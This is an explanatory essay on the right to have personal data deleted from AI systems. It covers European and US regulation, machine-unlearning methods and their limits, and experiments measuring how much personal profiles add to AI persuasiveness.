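France's data protection authority, CNIL, has published practical advice on personal data in shared weights. *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026) treats the training data and the trained model separately, and recommends that companies tell people whether the response to their request concerns the data or the model. Deleting someone from a training set is much like deleting them from any other large database. Before deleting someone from a model, the company has to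 find out whether the model contains anything about them.

CNIL doesn't require companies to keep training data, or the names in it, just to answer such requests. If a company can't find Elena, she can supply a username, a web address or a photo to help. For a language model, she could supply prompts that she thinks reveal her data, and CNIL recommends that developers have a procedure for testing the model with such prompts. A correct answer doesn't prove that the model memorized her data. The answer may be a guess, or the application around the model may have fetched the information from a website or a connected database. An operator can delete an entry from a connected database without changing the model.

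If the model contains her data, CNIL weighs the sensitivity of the data and the risk to the person against the burden of retraining on the company, including the computing, staff and money it requires and its environmental impact. In one of CNIL's two examples, a public figure asks for erasure from a large language model that properly informs users about public figures' roles. The developer may in principle refuse because retraining is so expensive. In the other, details of a person's insurance settlement appear in the answers of a model built for insurers. The company must in principle offer a solution, even though the person never objected to being in the training data.

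CNIL considers retraining without the person's data the most effective solution. A company can handle requests together in its next training run, as long as it meets the GDPR's deadline of one month, or three for complex cases. If retraining would take longer or cost too much, CNIL accepts filters on the model's outputs, provided the company shows that people can't get around them. It prefers filtering personal details from all outputs to filtering by a list of people who have complained, because an attacker could work out who is on the list from the gaps in the answers. It also warns companies that if the technology improves, they may have to grant requests they can currently refuse.

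Elena's case falls between CNIL's examples. She isn't famous, and a trace of her judo videos in a recommender's shared weights does her little harm, so the company would probably be allowed to refuse. But its argument from cost is weaker than a language model developer's, because a company like YouTube trains its recommender on new data every day. Elena might still not succeed, because training that starts from the previous day's weights carries over the effects of her data.

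CERRE would make retraining much rarer, reserving it as a last resort for very exceptional circumstances. Its report distinguishes removal, which takes data out of the training set, from suppression, which keeps certain content out of the answers. Neither guarantees the other, because a model retrained without Elena's data may still produce facts about her that it can infer from other material, and a filtered model still contains data that an attacker might extract. CERRE concludes that companies have to build erasure into a model's design because they can't rely on achieving it afterwards. Deleting one record before training is a one-line database operation, but deleting it from a finished state-of-the-art model can cost millions of dollars in computing.

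CERRE cites CNIL's guidance in support, but the two differ in emphasis. CNIL makes retraining the default and lets a company use filters instead if retraining is disproportionate, while CERRE would almost never require retraining.

CERRE is right about cost, and its advice suits predictive models of individuals especially well. A company can store what is specific to Elena in a separate file or row, delete it in seconds, and limit what the shared weights memorize. But better design does not help people whose data are already in a finished model. A test that takes the cost of compliance into account also works against such design, because it gives a company that mixes everyone's data inseparably a better excuse for refusing than it gives a company that keeps them separate. Regulators could correct for this by asking what erasure would have cost if the company had planned for it.

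Courts might accept suppression as a form of erasure. CERRE points to the 2014 ruling in which the Court of Justice of the European Union treated the removal of links from Google's search results as sufficient, although the newspaper pages stayed online. The comparison is limited because Google had no control over those pages, whereas a developer controls its own model's weights.

### What survives a deletion request

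Even a company that grants a deletion request will usually keep some of the data for a time, and a person who presses "delete" may delete less than she thinks.

A chat summary, for example, can outlast the chat it came from. If ChatGPT keeps a note about Elena's allergy after she deletes the chat in which she mentioned it, she can have the note deleted only if she knows it exists. A company could record which chats each note came from and delete the note once all of those chats are deleted. This would be simple for an allergy but much harder for a statement like "prefers quiet holidays", which the software may have pieced together from dozens of conversations.

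Backups are a more ordinary problem, and half of the authorities in the EDPB's survey raised concerns about them. Many organizations had no procedure for deleting a person from backups and waited for a newer copy to overwrite the old one, which took a month in some cases and much longer in others. The EDPB accepts that changing a backup isn't always advisable, because organizations need an intact copy to recover from incidents such as ransomware attacks. It expects them to keep track of erasure requests and apply them again when they restore a system. Otherwise, restoring a backup after a server failure could bring back Elena's embedding months after the company deleted it. How long a company may leave data in backups is still unclear, since the law requires only that erasure happen "without undue delay" and the EDPB is considering further guidance.

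Article 17 contains no specific exception for fraud prevention. A company that wants to keep a record of a stolen card or a banned account must show that it needs the record for a legal obligation or a legal claim, or that its interests override the person's objection. Any of these grounds could justify keeping the card number and the date of the fraud, but not a model of what the cardholder likes to watch.

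A court can also stop deletion for millions of people at once. In May 2025 a US magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT's outputs as possible evidence in a copyright lawsuit brought by the New York Times and other news outlets. The software developer Willison (2025) noted in *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats* that the order even covered temporary chats. OpenAI (2025) says in *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* that it normally removes deleted chats from its systems within 30 days, unless it must keep them for legal or security reasons. Under the order it had to keep them indefinitely for Free, Plus, Pro and Team users, but not for Enterprise or Edu customers. Elena's deleted holiday plans would have disappeared from her screen, but OpenAI would have kept a copy in separate storage that only a small legal and security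 team could access.

OpenAI's obligation to preserve new chats ended on September 26, 2025. MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025) reports that OpenAI agreed to keep preserving outputs from certain accounts, along with data from before that date, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. OpenAI describes the stored material as limited user data from April to September 2025. The period probably starts in April because chats deleted in the month before the order still existed when the judge issued it.

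The newspaper also demanded to read users' chats. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* says that the plaintiffs first asked for 1.4 billion conversations, and that OpenAI eventually complied with an order to give access to 20 million after removing or masking personal details. This is one party's account of a lawsuit that was still running in autumn 2026.

For European users, the preservation order was hard to reconcile with Article 17. The exception for legal obligations covers only the law of the EU and its member states, so an American court order doesn't qualify. The exception for legal claims has no such limit, but it applies only to data necessary for the claim. OpenAI would have had trouble showing that every deleted European chat was necessary for an American copyright case, especially since the parties later agreed to exclude European data.

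### Deletion in the United States

California's deletion right may not cover inferences, because the statute, as reproduced in Greenberg Traurig's *California Consumer Privacy Act*, limits that right to information that a business has collected "from the consumer". Bonta and Lee (2022) make this reading more plausible in the attorney general's *Opinion No. 20-303*, where they stress that the right to know covers information collected "about" the consumer, not just from her. They don't rule on deletion, but the contrast helps a company that wants to keep its inferences. This result is odd, since they also write that inferences "appear to be at the heart of the problems" that the law addresses.

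A court could treat a label that software derived entirely from Elena's clicks as collected from her. Until one does, she can partly protect herself by restricting how a company uses her data. Under the California Privacy Protection Agency's (2026) regulations, Californians can opt out of the sale of their data and limit the use of their sensitive information, including, in many cases, using it to infer characteristics about them.

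Data brokers, which sell information about people with whom they have no direct relationship, face a stricter rule. Under California's Delete Act of 2023, a resident can send a single deletion request to every registered broker through a state website, the Delete Request and Opt-out Platform. Since August 2026, brokers have had to check for new requests at least every 45 days and process them. The act covers all personal information related to the resident, whether or not the broker collected it from her, so brokers must delete inferences too. It doesn't cover what YouTube learns from its own users. *California Delete Act Exemptions* (Zwicky, 2026), a submission to Vermont's legislature, reproduces provisions that also exempt much credit-reporting and bank data from California's privacy law.

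The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has gone further than California or CNIL by making companies destroy whole models. In 2021 it settled with Everalbum, a photo storage app maker it had accused of misleading users about face recognition and keeping their photos after they deactivated their accounts. Everalbum had to delete those photos, the face embeddings it had made without users' express consent, and the face recognition models it had trained on users' photos. In 2022 the diet company WW, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to destroy algorithms built on data it had collected from children without their parents' permission.

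These orders cover raw records, person-specific state and shared parameters, but they give Elena no right of her own. The FTC decides whether to bring a case, must allege that the company broke the law, and usually obtains the order in a settlement that binds only that company. The EDPB's 2024 opinion on AI models says European regulators can also order a company to erase a model it trained unlawfully.

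The Everalbum order runs until 2041 unless the FTC changes it. In July 2025 the White House, in its AI Action Plan, told the agency to review its past orders and seek to modify or cancel any that unduly burden AI innovation. That December the FTC set aside its order against Rytr, an AI writing service it had accused of helping people produce fake reviews. The decision shows that a settlement can end early when the agency's priorities change, though it isn't a direct precedent because the Rytr order hadn't required the company to destroy a model.

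### A request from start to finish

Suppose Elena leaves a European social network after ten years. On March 2 she writes that she is closing her account, withdraws every consent, objects to marketing and profiling, and wants everything deleted. This wording helps because the network might otherwise treat her message as a request to hide her profile. The network has until April 2 to tell her what it has done. If the case is complex, it can take until June 2, but it must explain the delay to her by April 2.

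| What the network holds | What it should do | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Posts, photos and the log of her likes | Delete them | It no longer needs them |
| The label "likely to move house" | Delete it and inform the advertisers that received it | She objected to direct marketing |
| Embeddings, counters and weights filed under her account number | Delete them | They are her data, and she no longer has an account |
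| Shared weights | Probably leave them, but exclude her data from future training | Retraining for one ordinary user is likely to be disproportionate |
| Invoices for advertisements she bought for her judo club | Keep them until the tax deadline | Legal obligation |
| A report that someone broke into her account | Keep it, but only for this purpose | Possible legal claims |
| Backups | Let them expire, and delete her data again if it restores one | Changing them could damage them |

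The network must explain why it is keeping the invoices and the report, and tell her that she can complain to a regulator or go to court. CNIL also recommends telling her that her data may have influenced the shared weights, but the network might leave this out.

If the network doesn't reply, Elena can complain, but she shouldn't expect a large fine. The maximum is €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, but the fines given as examples in the EDPB's report are far smaller. The Dutch authority fined a company €6,000 for ignoring deletion requests, and a Finnish parking company had to pay €70,000 for violations that included keeping data too long. Most complaints to the Irish authority end in an amicable settlement. That may be enough for Elena, since a company can often close such a case by deleting the data.

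Elena's number is still in her friend Ruth's phone. If Ruth lets the network's app read her contacts, the network could start a new record of Elena. To prevent this, it would have to keep a scrambled version of Elena's number on a list of people whose data it must not collect. CNIL suggests that companies could use such lists to respect objections to web scraping. Elena asked the network to delete everything, but if she wants to stay deleted, she should let it keep that entry.

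## What deletion changes inside a trained system

If the social network grants Elena's request in full, its engineers will have to delete what it keeps under her account number, which is ordinary database work. They may also have to remove her influence from weights shaped by millions of other people, which is still a research problem.

### Deleting a vector or a memory file

Deleting an embedding or an assistant's notes should take a fraction of a second. Afterwards, the system should treat Elena's account like a new one. An engineer can check this by comparing her recommendations with those for an account opened the same morning.

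Deletion usually fails for mundane reasons. When told to delete a record, many databases mark it as deleted, hide it from ordinary searches and free the space in a later cleanup. Until then, any program that ignores the mark can still read the record. Search indexes for embeddings often work this way because they link each vector to its neighbors, and removing one breaks paths that other searches use. If nobody runs the cleanup, Elena's vector stays on disk.

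Copies of Elena's vector are harder to track. The ranking service may hold one in a cache that clears itself within hours, but an analyst may also have saved one last spring in an experiment file that won't be deleted automatically. A company can guard against some of these leftover copies by encrypting each user's records with a separate key. Destroying Elena's key then makes every encrypted copy unreadable, including those in backups.

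In many recommenders, the vectors that represent users are trained weights, so they change only when the company retrains. For *ERASE*, Lubitzsch, de Rijke and Schelter (2026) interviewed senior team leaders at European companies whose recommenders have millions of users. The leaders said that deletion requests take effect in the models only at the next weekly or monthly retraining, which can take up to a day.

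### An exact definition of unlearning

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data. The natural comparison is with a model retrained without those data. The two can't be required to have identical weights, because training typically starts from random weights and shuffles the examples, so even two runs on the same data produce different weights.

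The definition therefore compares probabilities. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, require that training on everything and then unlearning Elena's data produce the same distribution of models as training without her data in the first place. In symbols, *D* is the full dataset, *D_f* is the part to forget and *D_r* is the rest. *A* is the training procedure and *U* the unlearning procedure. *T* is any set of models, such as all those that would show a newcomer a judo video first. Unlearning is exact if, for every *T*,

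P[*A*(*D_r*) ∈ *T*] = P[*U*(*A*(*D*), *D_r*, *D_f*) ∈ *T*].

Approximate unlearning allows a small difference. Lubitzsch and colleagues give the standard form, called (ε, δ)-unlearning, which requires both of these for every *T*:

P[*A*(*D_r*) ∈ *T*] ≤ e^ε · P[*U*(*A*(*D*), *D_r*, *D_f*) ∈ *T*] + δ

P[*U*(*A*(*D*), *D_r*, *D_f*) ∈ *T*] ≤ e^ε · P[*A*(*D_r*) ∈ *T*] + δ

After deletion, no property of the model may be much more or less likely than it would be after retraining. The number ε limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and δ allows a small extra difference. Setting both to zero gives exact unlearning.

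Suppose 10 percent of retrained models would show a newcomer judo first. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.001, the share among unlearned models must lie between about 9.0 and 11.2 percent, so an observer would learn very little from seeing judo at the top. With ε = 3, the share could be anything from about half a percent to about 95 percent, so the guarantee would offer almost no protection. A company that advertises "certified" unlearning should therefore state its ε. Most approximate methods come with no such guarantee.

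Differential privacy, a related technique, limits how much any one person's data can affect the model during training. Bourtoule and colleagues argue that it can't replace unlearning, because the permitted influence is small but never zero. A limit of zero would prevent the model from learning anything. Their argument is correct by definition, but if the limit is tight enough, Elena may have little to gain from unlearning.

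### Retraining one piece at a time

Retraining from scratch meets the exact definition, but it is expensive. Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a cheaper method that still meets it, called SISA, for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training. The company has to adopt it before it trains the model:

1. It divides the data into separate shards, say 20, and puts each person's data in only one of them.
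2. It trains a separate model on each shard, with no exchange between the models.
3. Within each shard, it adds the data in slices and saves a copy of the weights before each new slice.
4. To make a prediction, it asks all 20 models and combines their answers, for instance by majority vote.

If Elena's data are in shard 7, they have affected only one of the 20 models. The company deletes her data and retrains that model from the last copy it saved before training on her slice. Retraining one model instead of 20 takes about a twentieth of the work. Slicing makes a single deletion at most 1.5 times faster again, on average, because the later stages of training use the most data and the company usually has to repeat them.

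The savings shrink when deletion requests arrive together. With 20 shards, each shard has a 95 percent chance of being unaffected by one randomly placed deletion and a 0.95^20, or 36 percent, chance of being unaffected by 20 of them. Twenty deletions therefore affect 20 × (1 − 0.95^20) shards on average, or about 12.8. Sixty deletions affect about 19, so the company saves little compared with retraining everything.

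In tests with 20 shards of 50 slices each, SISA processed eight deletions from a dataset of shopping records 4.63 times faster than full retraining, and 18 deletions from a set of house-number photos 2.45 times faster. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a much harder image collection with 1,000 categories, SISA processed 39 deletions only 1.36 times faster, and the share of images with the right label among the model's top five guesses fell by more than 19 points because each model was trained on too few examples of each category. Starting from a model already trained on public data reduced such losses considerably.

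Recommenders have the same problem because they learn about each person from similar people. If 20,000 users watch both judo and cooking videos, a model trained on one of 20 shards gets data from only about 1,000 of them. In *Obliviate*, Prakash, Singh and colleagues (2026) name this loss and the burden of repeated requests as main weaknesses of sharding. A very large platform could split its data into more shards, since each would still contain plenty, but it would also receive more requests.

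An adapter trained only on Elena's data is like a shard that contains only one person's data, so the company can remove her data's influence by deleting the adapter. It needs to retrain only if it also used her data to train the shared weights.

### Subtracting one person's influence from a recommender

Approximate methods leave most of the model unchanged and estimate how Elena's data affected it. A simple example is a model that consists of one number, the average rating of a film on a ten-point scale. Three people rated the film 1, 2 and 3, and Elena rated it 6, so the average is 3. Elena's rating pulls upward with a strength of 3, its distance from the average, and this balances the combined downward pull of the other ratings.

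Without Elena's pull, the number should fall. The method divides her pull by the curvature, which measures how strongly the ratings hold the number in place and here equals 4, one for each rating. The estimate is 3 − 3/4 = 2.25, while retraining would give (1 + 2 + 3)/3 = 2. The estimate is too high because the curvature still includes Elena's rating. With a million ratings, the error would be negligible.

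For a full recommender, the calculation is θ + *H*⁻¹*g*, where θ is the trained weights, *g* is the gradient of the prediction error on Elena's records, and *H* is a matrix that describes the curvature of the error surface. With 370 million weights, *H* would have 370 million rows and as many columns, so nobody can compute it in full. The formula also assumes that the error surface is bowl-shaped near the trained weights, which is only roughly true of neural networks.

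Prakash and colleagues replace the matrix with statistics that the training software already keeps. They store the correction in a small adapter and extend it to users and items connected with the deleted data. These changes can make recommendations worse, so a second stage adjusts the adapter to rank deleted items below others while keeping predictions for a sample of the remaining data close to the old ones. They report success with deletions of up to 20 percent of the data, up to three times as fast as methods based on retraining.

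This design has two problems as a response to a deletion request. First, it pushes judo down Elena's list of recommendations. A model that had never seen her judo clicks might still recommend judo to someone like her, so this goes further than forgetting and could itself reveal what she deleted. Second, the adapter leaves the original weights unchanged. Prakash and colleagues mention this as an advantage because it makes unlearning reversible, but anyone who detaches the adapter gets the old model back.

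The best comparison of such methods is by Lubitzsch and colleagues, who tested seven of them on nine datasets and nine kinds of recommender. In one scenario, users wanted to remove a sensitive category from their history, such as alcohol for someone with an addiction. The researchers measured the share of these users who still had an item from that category among their top 20 recommendations. With film ratings, the four methods that could run came within about 1.5 percentage points of a retrained model. With data from the grocery service Instacart, one method broke down, and for the other six the share was 23 to 52 percentage points higher than with retraining.

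In most of Lubitzsch and colleagues' experiments, at least one deletion method matched retraining, but no method did well everywhere, and many got worse as deletion requests accumulated. Most fell short of the researchers' standard for practical use, which is to be about 1,000 times faster than retraining and nearly as effective. Since many companies retrain every week or month anyway, the most dependable option for a recommender is probably to delete the records and train the next version from scratch instead of continuing from the old weights.

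### Unlearning in language models

Retraining a large language model for one person is out of the question for most developers, so research has concentrated on further training that makes a finished model worse at particular material. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to make a text more likely. The oldest of these methods, gradient ascent, adjusts them to make it less likely. Done without restraint, this ruins the model, so developers usually add a second goal:

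total loss = forgetting loss + λ × loss on material to keep.

A larger λ protects the model's general ability but allows less forgetting. Newer methods train the model to avoid the unwanted text as a bad answer, train it on random answers, or push its internal activations toward a random target. Researchers test these methods by experiment, but there is no guarantee that the result resembles a model retrained without the text.

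Much of this forgetting is easy to reverse. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) had a six-billion-parameter model unlearn a set of scientific abstracts and computer code. One method cut its accuracy on that material from 78.9 percent to as little as 66.2 percent, but one more round of training on the same material brought accuracy back to about 77 percent.

That result alone doesn't prove the information stayed in the model, because the researchers had just taught it the material again. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) uses a better control, giving the same extra training to a model that never had the data and checking whether the unlearned model recovers faster. Xu and colleagues also found that performance improved, though more slowly, after training on unrelated text. That text can't have taught the model the deleted material, so the model probably still held some of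 it.

Ideally, deletion would remove the material permanently and leave everything else intact. Xu and colleagues found one case that seemed to do both. More often, the material could be recovered, or a long series of requests damaged the model's performance on everything, sometimes beyond repair. For a company that receives deletion requests every day, this cumulative damage may matter more than the result of any single test.

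Compression can also undo unlearning. Companies often compress a model by storing its weights with fewer digits, which makes it cheaper to run. Suppose unlearning moves a weight from 0.41 to 0.44. If the compressed format has only 16 evenly spaced values between −1 and 1, both numbers round to 0.47 and the change disappears. With 256 values, they remain different. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that compression can weaken forgetting more than it harms the model's general usefulness.

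*Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) attributes this to developers keeping their changes small to protect the rest of the model. In its tests, the forgetting produced by unrestrained gradient ascent survived strong compression, but the method badly damaged the model's abilities. The problem may be solvable, because the method in *KUDA* (2026) kept most of its forgetting after compression, although the strongest compression made the model somewhat less useful. Developers should at least test the compressed version that customers will use, because that version might reveal Elena's data.

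Deletion is also difficult because facts about a person are connected. Nolte, Finck and Meding (2025), in *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models*, edited an older model, GPT-J, to change its answer about the name of the US president. The edit worked on the tested question, but the model still answered a related question based on the old fact. Similarly, a developer might remove Elena's street from a model that can still name her neighborhood.

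Nearly all of this evidence comes from models with one to eight billion parameters, far smaller than the ones behind current chat assistants. Larger models memorize more of their training data, so unlearning may be harder in them, but these experiments don't show whether it is.

### Proving deletion to an outsider

Elena can't tell from a chatbot's responses whether the deletion worked. If she asks about herself and gets no answer, the developer may have removed her data or put a filter in front of the model. The model may also never have contained anything about her.

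*Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025), a survey of verification methods, divides them into tests of a model's behavior and tests of its parameters. Behavior is easier to examine but gives weak evidence. A test that detects traces of Elena's data shows that unlearning has failed, but one that detects none may have been too weak to find them. Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, conclude that checking only a model's answers can't establish deletion.

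An auditor can't settle the question from the weights either. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) shows that training on two datasets with no records in common can produce the same weights. A company could therefore present weights that look right whether or not it had used Elena's data. The paper concludes that an auditor has to examine the procedure the company used to train and change the model.

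A company could use a cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof to prove that it followed the procedure without revealing its model or its users' data. *zkUnlearner* (2025) develops this approach. The proof covers only the data and model the company submits, so an auditor would still have to check that nobody kept a second copy of Elena's log and that the company deleted the old model.

Evidence that a company deleted someone's data can also compromise that person's privacy. In *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026) judged eleven language-model unlearning methods by four standards: how thoroughly the model forgets, how much ability it retains, whether an outsider can tell which data someone asked to delete, and whether the company can show that unlearning affected those data. To meet the last standard, the company compares the original and unlearned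 models and looks for a much larger change on the data it was asked to delete than on the rest. But if the unlearned model behaves oddly whenever Elena comes up, outsiders may infer that the original was trained on her data and that she asked for their deletion.

None of the eleven methods met all four standards. Three met every standard except retained ability, and another failed only because it revealed what had been deleted. Tiwary and colleagues then added two stages, which improved average scores on all four standards. But in the second stage, the original model, which still contains the deleted data, drafts each answer, and the system discards drafts that the comparison flags. A company could therefore produce good evidence of deletion while still running the model it was supposed to change. For now, a regulator who can inspect the logs, the training data and the list of models in use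 is likely to learn more than Elena could from any test of answers.

### Removing data and preventing outputs

Researchers use "unlearning" for both removing data and discarding draft outputs, although these are different tasks. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) argue in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, a broad critique of the field, that confusing the two leads lawmakers to expect too much of unlearning. CERRE's distinction between removal and suppression comes from their work.

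Strictly, removing Elena's data means training a new model without it. This works for separate items in a training set, as long as someone can identify them. If Elena wants photos of herself removed, the company has to decide whether that includes family pictures and photos where she walks past in the background.

A new model trained without the deleted items may still produce something like them. Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on openly licensed pictures. Some of those pictures were personal photographs that showed Mickey Mouse, and the generator can draw something very like him on request. A language model could produce Elena's phone number even after its developer had deleted every record that contained it, because the model has learned what phone numbers look like.

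To suppress Elena's number, a filter has to recognize it, so the company must keep the number in some form. The same filter could block answers about another person with her name. But CERRE notes that small developers who build on somebody else's model often lack the technical capacity to remove data from its weights, so suppression may be their only option.

Bogen and colleagues conclude that the right method depends on the purpose of the request. If Elena objects that a company used her data without consent, removing it may fully resolve her complaint, even if the new model can still guess things about her from other people's data. If she fears what the model might reveal, she needs control over its outputs, and removing her data may achieve little.

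Their argument is strongest for generative models, which can produce the same fact in countless wordings. Suppression is simpler in a recommender. The company can stop calculating scores for Elena's account and show her the same feed as everyone else. That works as long as the company recognizes her, and it may not if she opens a new account.

### Predicting a person whose data are gone

Suppose the company has deleted Elena's log, her vector and all copies, and retrained the shared weights from scratch without her data. The new system meets the definition of exact unlearning, but it can still predict her behavior as soon as it gets some new information about her, because it has learned from other people which tastes tend to go together.

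Bogen and colleagues describe the same problem in a chatbot. A developer retrains a model without one person's data but keeps the data of many similar people. Someone then enters a few facts about the missing person, perhaps age and address, and asks about that person's health. The model combines those facts with the patterns it learned from the others, and its answer may reveal something sensitive even though the developer has unlearned everything it was asked to.

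The two-number embedding shows how quickly a recommender can recover after a deletion. Before her click on Article B, Elena's vector was (1.2, −0.5). When she opens a new account, the system starts her vector at (0, 0), which gives every article a 50 percent chance of a click. Articles A and B keep the vectors the system learned from other readers, (1.0, 0.4) and (−0.6, 1.0). The system shows her an article like A, which she opens, and then one like B, which she ignores. After each response, it updates her vector using the same training rule and step size (0.5) as before.

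The first click moves her vector to 0.5 × 0.5 × (1.0, 0.4), or (0.25, 0.10). The system then gives B a 49 percent chance. When she ignores B, the rule moves her vector away from it, to about (0.40, −0.14). The table shows what happens if she keeps responding the same way.

| Responses since her return | Vector | Chance of clicking A | Chance of clicking B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 50% | 50% |
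| 2 | (0.40, −0.14) | 58% | 41% |
| 4 | (0.72, −0.26) | 65% | 33% |
| 8 | (1.23, −0.43) | 74% | 24% |
| Deleted vector | (1.2, −0.5) | 73% | 23% |

After two responses, her new vector points in almost the same direction as the deleted one, so the system would rank articles for her in nearly the same order. After eight responses, its predictions are within about a percentage point of the old ones.

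The example is simplified. Someone with a 73 percent chance of opening articles like A would skip about one in four, so the system would need more responses to average out these chance skips. A real embedding also has far more than two numbers. But a system like YouTube's calculates the embedding directly from a list of videos, so it could produce one from the first few that Elena watches. Sometimes a stored profile isn't needed at all. In the shopping study, a language model needed only seven survey answers.

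Deletion still removes information that a few clicks won't restore. In the surveys that Ahn and colleagues analyzed, people's past answers were a much better guide to their quirks than a language model's guesses. A rebuilt vector would soon place Elena among the judo fans and cooks, but it wouldn't show that she had spent one winter three years ago watching videos about depression. Deletion protects that history, but it doesn't prevent predictions based on what she does next.

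## Whether knowing the person makes an AI more persuasive

Elena would have less reason to object to being predictable if nobody could use the predictions to change her mind. Whether a company can do so depends on how persuasive its AI is with people it knows nothing about, and on how much more persuasive it becomes with a model of the listener.

Suppose 10 of every 100 people would sign a petition anyway, 30 sign after talking to a chatbot that knows nothing about them, and 31 sign after talking to the same chatbot with access to their profiles. The conversation adds 20 percentage points and the profiles add one, so deleting every profile would lose only that one point. To measure the profiles' effect, researchers have to run the same AI with and without them, because comparing a well-informed AI with a human mixes the effect of the profiles with the effect of the AI itself.

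### What an AI can do without a profile

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence on AI's general persuasive power. People rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about a nonpolitical topic. Elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, moved people 8.3 points more than the control chat did. The AI moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. In a separate experiment with real money, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations for Save the Children.

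The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it can supply. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI's replies to human length and speed, it was no more persuasive than debaters who had practiced against it.

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports that seven models were more persuasive than real campaign advertisements in experiments with 19,145 people. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), 407 people made a decision in an invented scenario, about which they had no prior opinions, while an assistant argued against the experts' recommendation. The results suggest that people defer to the assistant over the experts even without personalization.

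Most of these experiments measure opinions, which may be a poor guide to what Elena would sign or buy. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, collected 17,950 responses and found that AI could get people to sign real petitions and give to charity. But they found no correlation between its effects on attitudes and on behavior, so nearly everything researchers know about personalization may not carry over to what people do.

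### Four uses of a model of the listener

Suppose an advertising agency wants Elena to join a new judo club. It could use a model of her in four ways, some of which researchers have studied much more than others.

| Use | What the agency does | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing whom to approach | Picks Elena from a million users because the model suggests an advertisement would change her decision | Indirect evidence only |
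| Tailoring the argument | Tells Elena about the children's classes and Tom about the price | Many randomized experiments, mostly with a few facts about each person |
| Choosing the moment | Writes to her the week her old club raises its fees | No direct test in the experiments below |
| Rehearsing on a simulated person | Tries 50 messages on her digital twin and sends the one it likes best | Tests of how well simulations predict ratings and clicks, but not of the whole procedure |

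### Debates with and without personal facts

Early experiments on tailoring AI messages to their readers gave conflicting results. *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, a 2024 working paper by Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, summarizes three of them. Political messages that used people's demographics did no better than generic ones, messages matched to psychological profiles did clearly better, and political advertisements rewritten to suit readers' personalities did slightly better. All three experiments tested written messages, so their results don't cover conversations in which the AI can reply.

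*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), the final version of that work, reports probably the most quoted experiment on the subject. In it, 900 people took part in 600 ten-minute debates on questions such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms. The software assigned each participant a random side and an opponent, either GPT-4 or another person. Half the opponents received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. The researchers told GPT-4 to use these facts to make its arguments more convincing. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

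The researchers compared each group with debates between two humans in which neither had personal facts. They report the change in the odds that a participant ended up agreeing more with the opponent:

- GPT-4 with the six facts: 81.2 percent higher (95 percent confidence interval 26.0 to 160.7)
- GPT-4 without them: 21.9 percent higher (−16.2 to 77.3)
- a human with the six facts: 15.7 percent lower (−42.2 to 23.0).

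The 81.2 percent figure compares GPT-4 with the six facts to a human without them, so it doesn't isolate the effect of personal data. *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) nonetheless cites the result as highlighting "the potency of personalization". Comparing GPT-4 with and without the facts does isolate their effect, and the odds are about 49 percent higher with them (1.812 / 1.219).

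The paper originally reported this difference as statistically significant. In September 2026, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues published *Author Correction* (2026) to fix a calculation error. The corrected confidence interval runs from −2.9 to 127.6 percent, and the p-value is 0.07 instead of 0.04. The researchers now write that this comparison alone cannot establish that personalization gives GPT-4 an additional advantage. The best estimate is still a sizable gain, but the experiment was too small to rule out no gain.

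The design may also have favored personalization. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage, so it couldn't overwhelm anyone with facts. In a reply that short, picking the right argument for the listener probably matters more than in a long one.

### A much larger test

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated a statement from 0 to 100, talked with a model set up to change their view, and rated the statement again. The researchers randomly varied the model, its training, its instructions and the information it had about the participant.

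The researchers personalized the chatbot in three ways. In the simplest, the prompt included the participant's initial rating and a written explanation of it. In the second, they fine-tuned models on earlier conversations, along with each participant's rating, explanation and nine facts such as age, ideology and party. In the third, a separate model used the same kinds of information to predict which of several possible replies would change the participant's mind most, and the chatbot sent that reply.

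Personalization added 0.43 points on average (95 percent confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method of personalizing added more than one point in any experiment. The interval excludes zero, so the gain is real, but other changes added much more.

| Change | Added persuasion (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Information about the listener | 0.43 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 |
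| An instruction to supply facts and evidence, compared with "be as persuasive as you can" | 2.29 |
| Selecting each reply with a model that predicts belief change, in open-weight models | 2.32 |
| A conversation with GPT-4o instead of a 200-word message from it | 2.94 |
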